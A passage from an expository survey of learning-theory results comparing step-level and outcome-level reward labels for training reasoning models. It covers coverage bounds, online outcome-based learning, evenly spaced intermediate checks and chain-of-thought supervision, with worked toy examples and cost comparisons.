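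Liu and colleagues also assume a single correct path. Most mathematics problems have many correct solutions, which makes successes easier to find. They also assume only two options at each point, so ruling out one reveals the other. If there were 100 options, a first-error label would still leave 99. The learner would fail about 50 times per choice on average, or about 500 times over ten choices. That is far fewer than the 10²⁰ possible paths, but far more than the roughly five failures expected with two options. In the InT experiment on olympiad problems, restarting from a correct prefix likewise did not help a model that could not find a better next step.

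### When outcome labels are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare step labels and outcome labels for learning from a fixed collection of attempts. Step labels give the reward for every step, while outcome labels give only the total. They prove that learning from outcome labels takes at most polynomially more data as the number of steps grows, provided that the data cover the situations that matter.

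Coverage compares how often the policy that produced the data and the new policy that the learner wants to evaluate reach a given state and take a given action there. If the new policy reaches a state and takes a certain action there in 40% of its attempts, and this happens in 5% of the attempts in the data, the ratio is 8. The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest such ratio over all states and actions. A small C means that the data contain plenty of examples of everything the new policy does.

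For example, a quiz might have ten true-or-false questions, each worth an unknown number of points. The data are answer sheets that students filled in at random, with only the total score on each. A new policy that always gives the same ten answers gives each one twice as often as the random sheets do, so C is 2. But on average only one in 1,024 random sheets matches all ten answers, so a cruder analysis that compared whole attempts would use a ratio of 1,024 instead of 2.

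The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them. For a policy with coverage C, the error in its estimated average reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(R / δ) / n)

where n is the number of attempts, R is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

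The main difficulty in the proof is that errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. Suppose the learner overvalues question 1 by 0.3 points and undervalues question 2 by the same amount. On a sheet with both answers right, the errors cancel and the total is correct. But a quarter of the random sheets have only the first answer right, and their totals are off by 0.3, so the mistake can be detected.

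Jia and colleagues extend this argument to longer tasks. They assume that what happens after a state does not depend on how the attempt reached it. If the fitted rewards before a common state were too high in some attempts and too low in others, the later steps could not cancel the error every time, and many totals would be wrong. So if the totals are accurate, the error built up before a common state must be about the same across attempts. The remaining states are rare in the data, and the new policy reaches them at most C times as often as they appear there.

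A polynomial factor can still be large. The formula implies that the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight, and at 100 steps H³ is a million. The formula gives an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove such factors.

### Why both results hold

The task with ten choices fits Jia and colleagues' framework. If the first error scores −1 and every other step scores 0, the total is −1 for a failure and 0 for a success, which is the same information an outcome label gives.

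But the data cover this task very poorly. Each path leads to a different state, so on average only one random attempt in 1,024 makes nine correct choices and then the correct last one. A policy that knows the path does this every time, so C is 1,024. For H choices, C is 2^H, and Jia and colleagues' bound also grows exponentially with H.

First-error labels would not help much with a fixed set of random attempts either. Only one attempt in 512 gets the first nine choices right, and only those attempts can show which tenth choice is correct. The labels help so much in Liu and colleagues' proof because the policy makes new attempts each time it learns a choice, and those attempts begin with the choices it has already learned. Their learner has to find its first success, whereas Jia and colleagues' learner has data that already cover successful behaviour.

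Language models that write solutions are closer to the task with separate paths than to the quiz. The next token can depend on everything written so far, so two attempts share a state only if they match word for word up to that point. Jia and colleagues note that their coverage measure essentially reduces to the ratio for whole attempts here. Their result is more useful for agents that return to the same situations, such as the household agents that GiGPO compares in the same kitchen.

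### Step rewards computed from outcomes

Jia and colleagues also show that a trainer can compute suitable step rewards from outcomes alone. One such reward is a step's advantage, which is how much the step changes some fixed policy's chance of success. The expected total advantage of a new policy's steps equals the new policy's success rate minus the fixed policy's. The fixed policy's rate is constant, so the new policy whose steps have the highest expected total advantage also succeeds most often.

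Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it, without subtracting the chance before it, can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the current policy always uses a familiar method that succeeds 60% of the time. If it started an unfamiliar method, it would always take a wrong second step, although the right second step would always lead to success.

| Method | Success rate | Sum of the chances after each step | Sum of the advantages |
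|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Unfamiliar, with the right second step | 100% | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1 = +0.4 |

Adding up the chances counts the same 60% twice, which favours the familiar method. Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate chances of this kind, so adding them up as rewards can cause the same problem.

The trainer still has to estimate the advantages, which can be as hard as finding a success. In the task with ten choices, a random policy that has made the right first choice needs 512 continuations on average to produce one success.

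### Learning online from outcomes

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has to collect its own attempts. They replace coverage with coverability, which is the best coverage that any single data distribution could provide for all the policies under consideration. Coverability is 2 for the quiz and 1,024 for the task with ten choices.

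When coverability is low, outcome labels are again almost as good as step labels. Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs at most about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm with step rewards. The learner has to estimate the step rewards and the value of each action at the same time, because if it fits the rewards first and then uses them to decide where to explore, it can keep returning to places where it learns nothing new.

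The researchers also construct a two-step task on which learning from outcome labels takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step labels. The learner knows how its actions change the state, but has to discover a reward function with d unknown dimensions. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs about d²/ε² attempts if it sees a reward after each step, but a number that grows exponentially with d if it sees only the total.

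A simpler, invented example shows how a total reward can give a learner less information than its parts. A learner has to find a secret position on a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. The first reward is the dial's distance from the secret position. The second is 1,000 minus that distance, plus a bonus at the secret position. A learner that sees the first reward can set the dial to 0, where the reward equals the secret position. The two rewards add up to 1,000 everywhere except at the secret position, so a learner that sees only the total has to try the positions one by one.

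Outcome labels can therefore fail on short tasks too. But the researchers designed the two-step task as a worst case for their proof, and they do not claim that rewards in mathematics or agent tasks hide each other in this way.

### Labelling every k-th step

A trainer can also label only some of the steps. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcome labels a learner needs to tell whether a particular step was sound. Later steps blur the evidence, because they may repair an error or spoil a sound solution. For step t of H, the number of labels needed is at least

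(1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

Δ² measures how much the error changes the situation immediately after step t, and η now stands for the largest share of that difference that survives each later step. The learner's false-alarm and missed-error rates may sum to at most ε.

Suppose each later step has a 5% chance of fixing a faulty solution and a 5% chance of breaking a correct one. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81, and after 20 more steps at most 1.5% of the original difference remains. A model that often corrects itself may therefore solve more problems while its outcome labels carry less information about its early mistakes.

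A check at an intermediate step reduces the number of steps the evidence has to pass through. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best for the hardest step to judge if every step blurs the evidence equally. The table applies the formula to a 60-step solution with η = 0.81, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The last column gives the minimum number of labelled attempts needed to judge the hardest step.

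| Spacing of the checks | Checks before the final answer | Minimum number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 2.5 million |
| Every 30 steps | 1 | 4,500 |
| Every 20 steps | 2 | 550 |
| Every 10 steps | 5 | 67 |
| Every 5 steps | 11 | 23 |

One check halfway through reduces the minimum by a factor of more than 500, while going from five checks to eleven reduces it about threefold. More outcome labels help much less. With η = 0.81, doubling their number lets the learner judge steps only about three places further from the end.

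These savings require each check to judge the whole solution so far. In the fraction solution, a checker at line 6 who asks only whether x = 7 follows from 5x = 6x − 7 would answer yes and miss the mistake in line 5. Uesato and colleagues' rule marks everything after a major mistake as incorrect, so a checker following it would mark line 6 incorrect, showing that the solution had already gone wrong.

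Emadi shows that the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the number of steps in a solution to keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially. If some steps blur the evidence more than others, the trainer should place checks closer together around those steps.

### Learning from complete demonstrations

Some theoretical work on "chain-of-thought supervision" studies learning from an expert's outputs rather than from labels on the learner's own attempts. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026), the expert chooses each token by a fixed rule, and the learner sees either the expert's complete chain of tokens or only the final token. The learner must then predict the expert's final answer to new questions.

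If the learner sees complete chains, the number of examples it needs does not depend on their length. If it sees only final answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between. Both results require a limit on how varied the expert's possible rules are.

These results support training on worked solutions, but they do not show that marking errors helps. A demonstration of the task with ten choices would reveal the whole path without any failed attempts. The final answers that Hanneke and colleagues consider also give the learner more information than an outcome label does, because they show the correct answer even when the learner would have got it wrong.

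### What the theorems leave out

The learners in these proofs do not start with a language model's knowledge. A model that already knows how to multiply out a bracket can recognise the mistake in line 5 without seeing thousands of failures. Fan and colleagues' TIPS method, for example, needed only 3,200 outcome labels.

Wrong step labels weaken the case for locating errors. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires a detector that always finds the first error, which the PRM in their experiments did not do. In the task with ten choices, if the learner relies on five labels that are each right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the learner can take a majority vote over several labels at each choice, which takes more labels but keeps most of the advantage. Emadi's framework also allows for random mistakes in the checks. But a judge that makes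 the same mistake every time will keep misleading the learner, however many labels it provides.

The theorems also assume a fixed division into steps. A model can write the same solution in six lines or twelve, and Jia and colleagues' bound would differ by a factor of eight between the two. In Liu and colleagues' model, only one path is correct, and any step off it is wrong and leads to failure, but real solutions also contain errors that are harmless or later corrected.

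The proofs measure the number of attempts but leave out the cost of labelling them. To find the correct path through ten choices, a learner needs about 512 attempts with outcome labels, or six attempts and five first-error labels. First-error labels are therefore worth buying if each costs less than about 100 attempts. But if the learner already makes each choice correctly 95% of the time, it needs an average of 1.7 attempts with outcome labels and 1.5 with first-error labels, so a first-error label is worth buying only if it costs less than about a third of an attempt.
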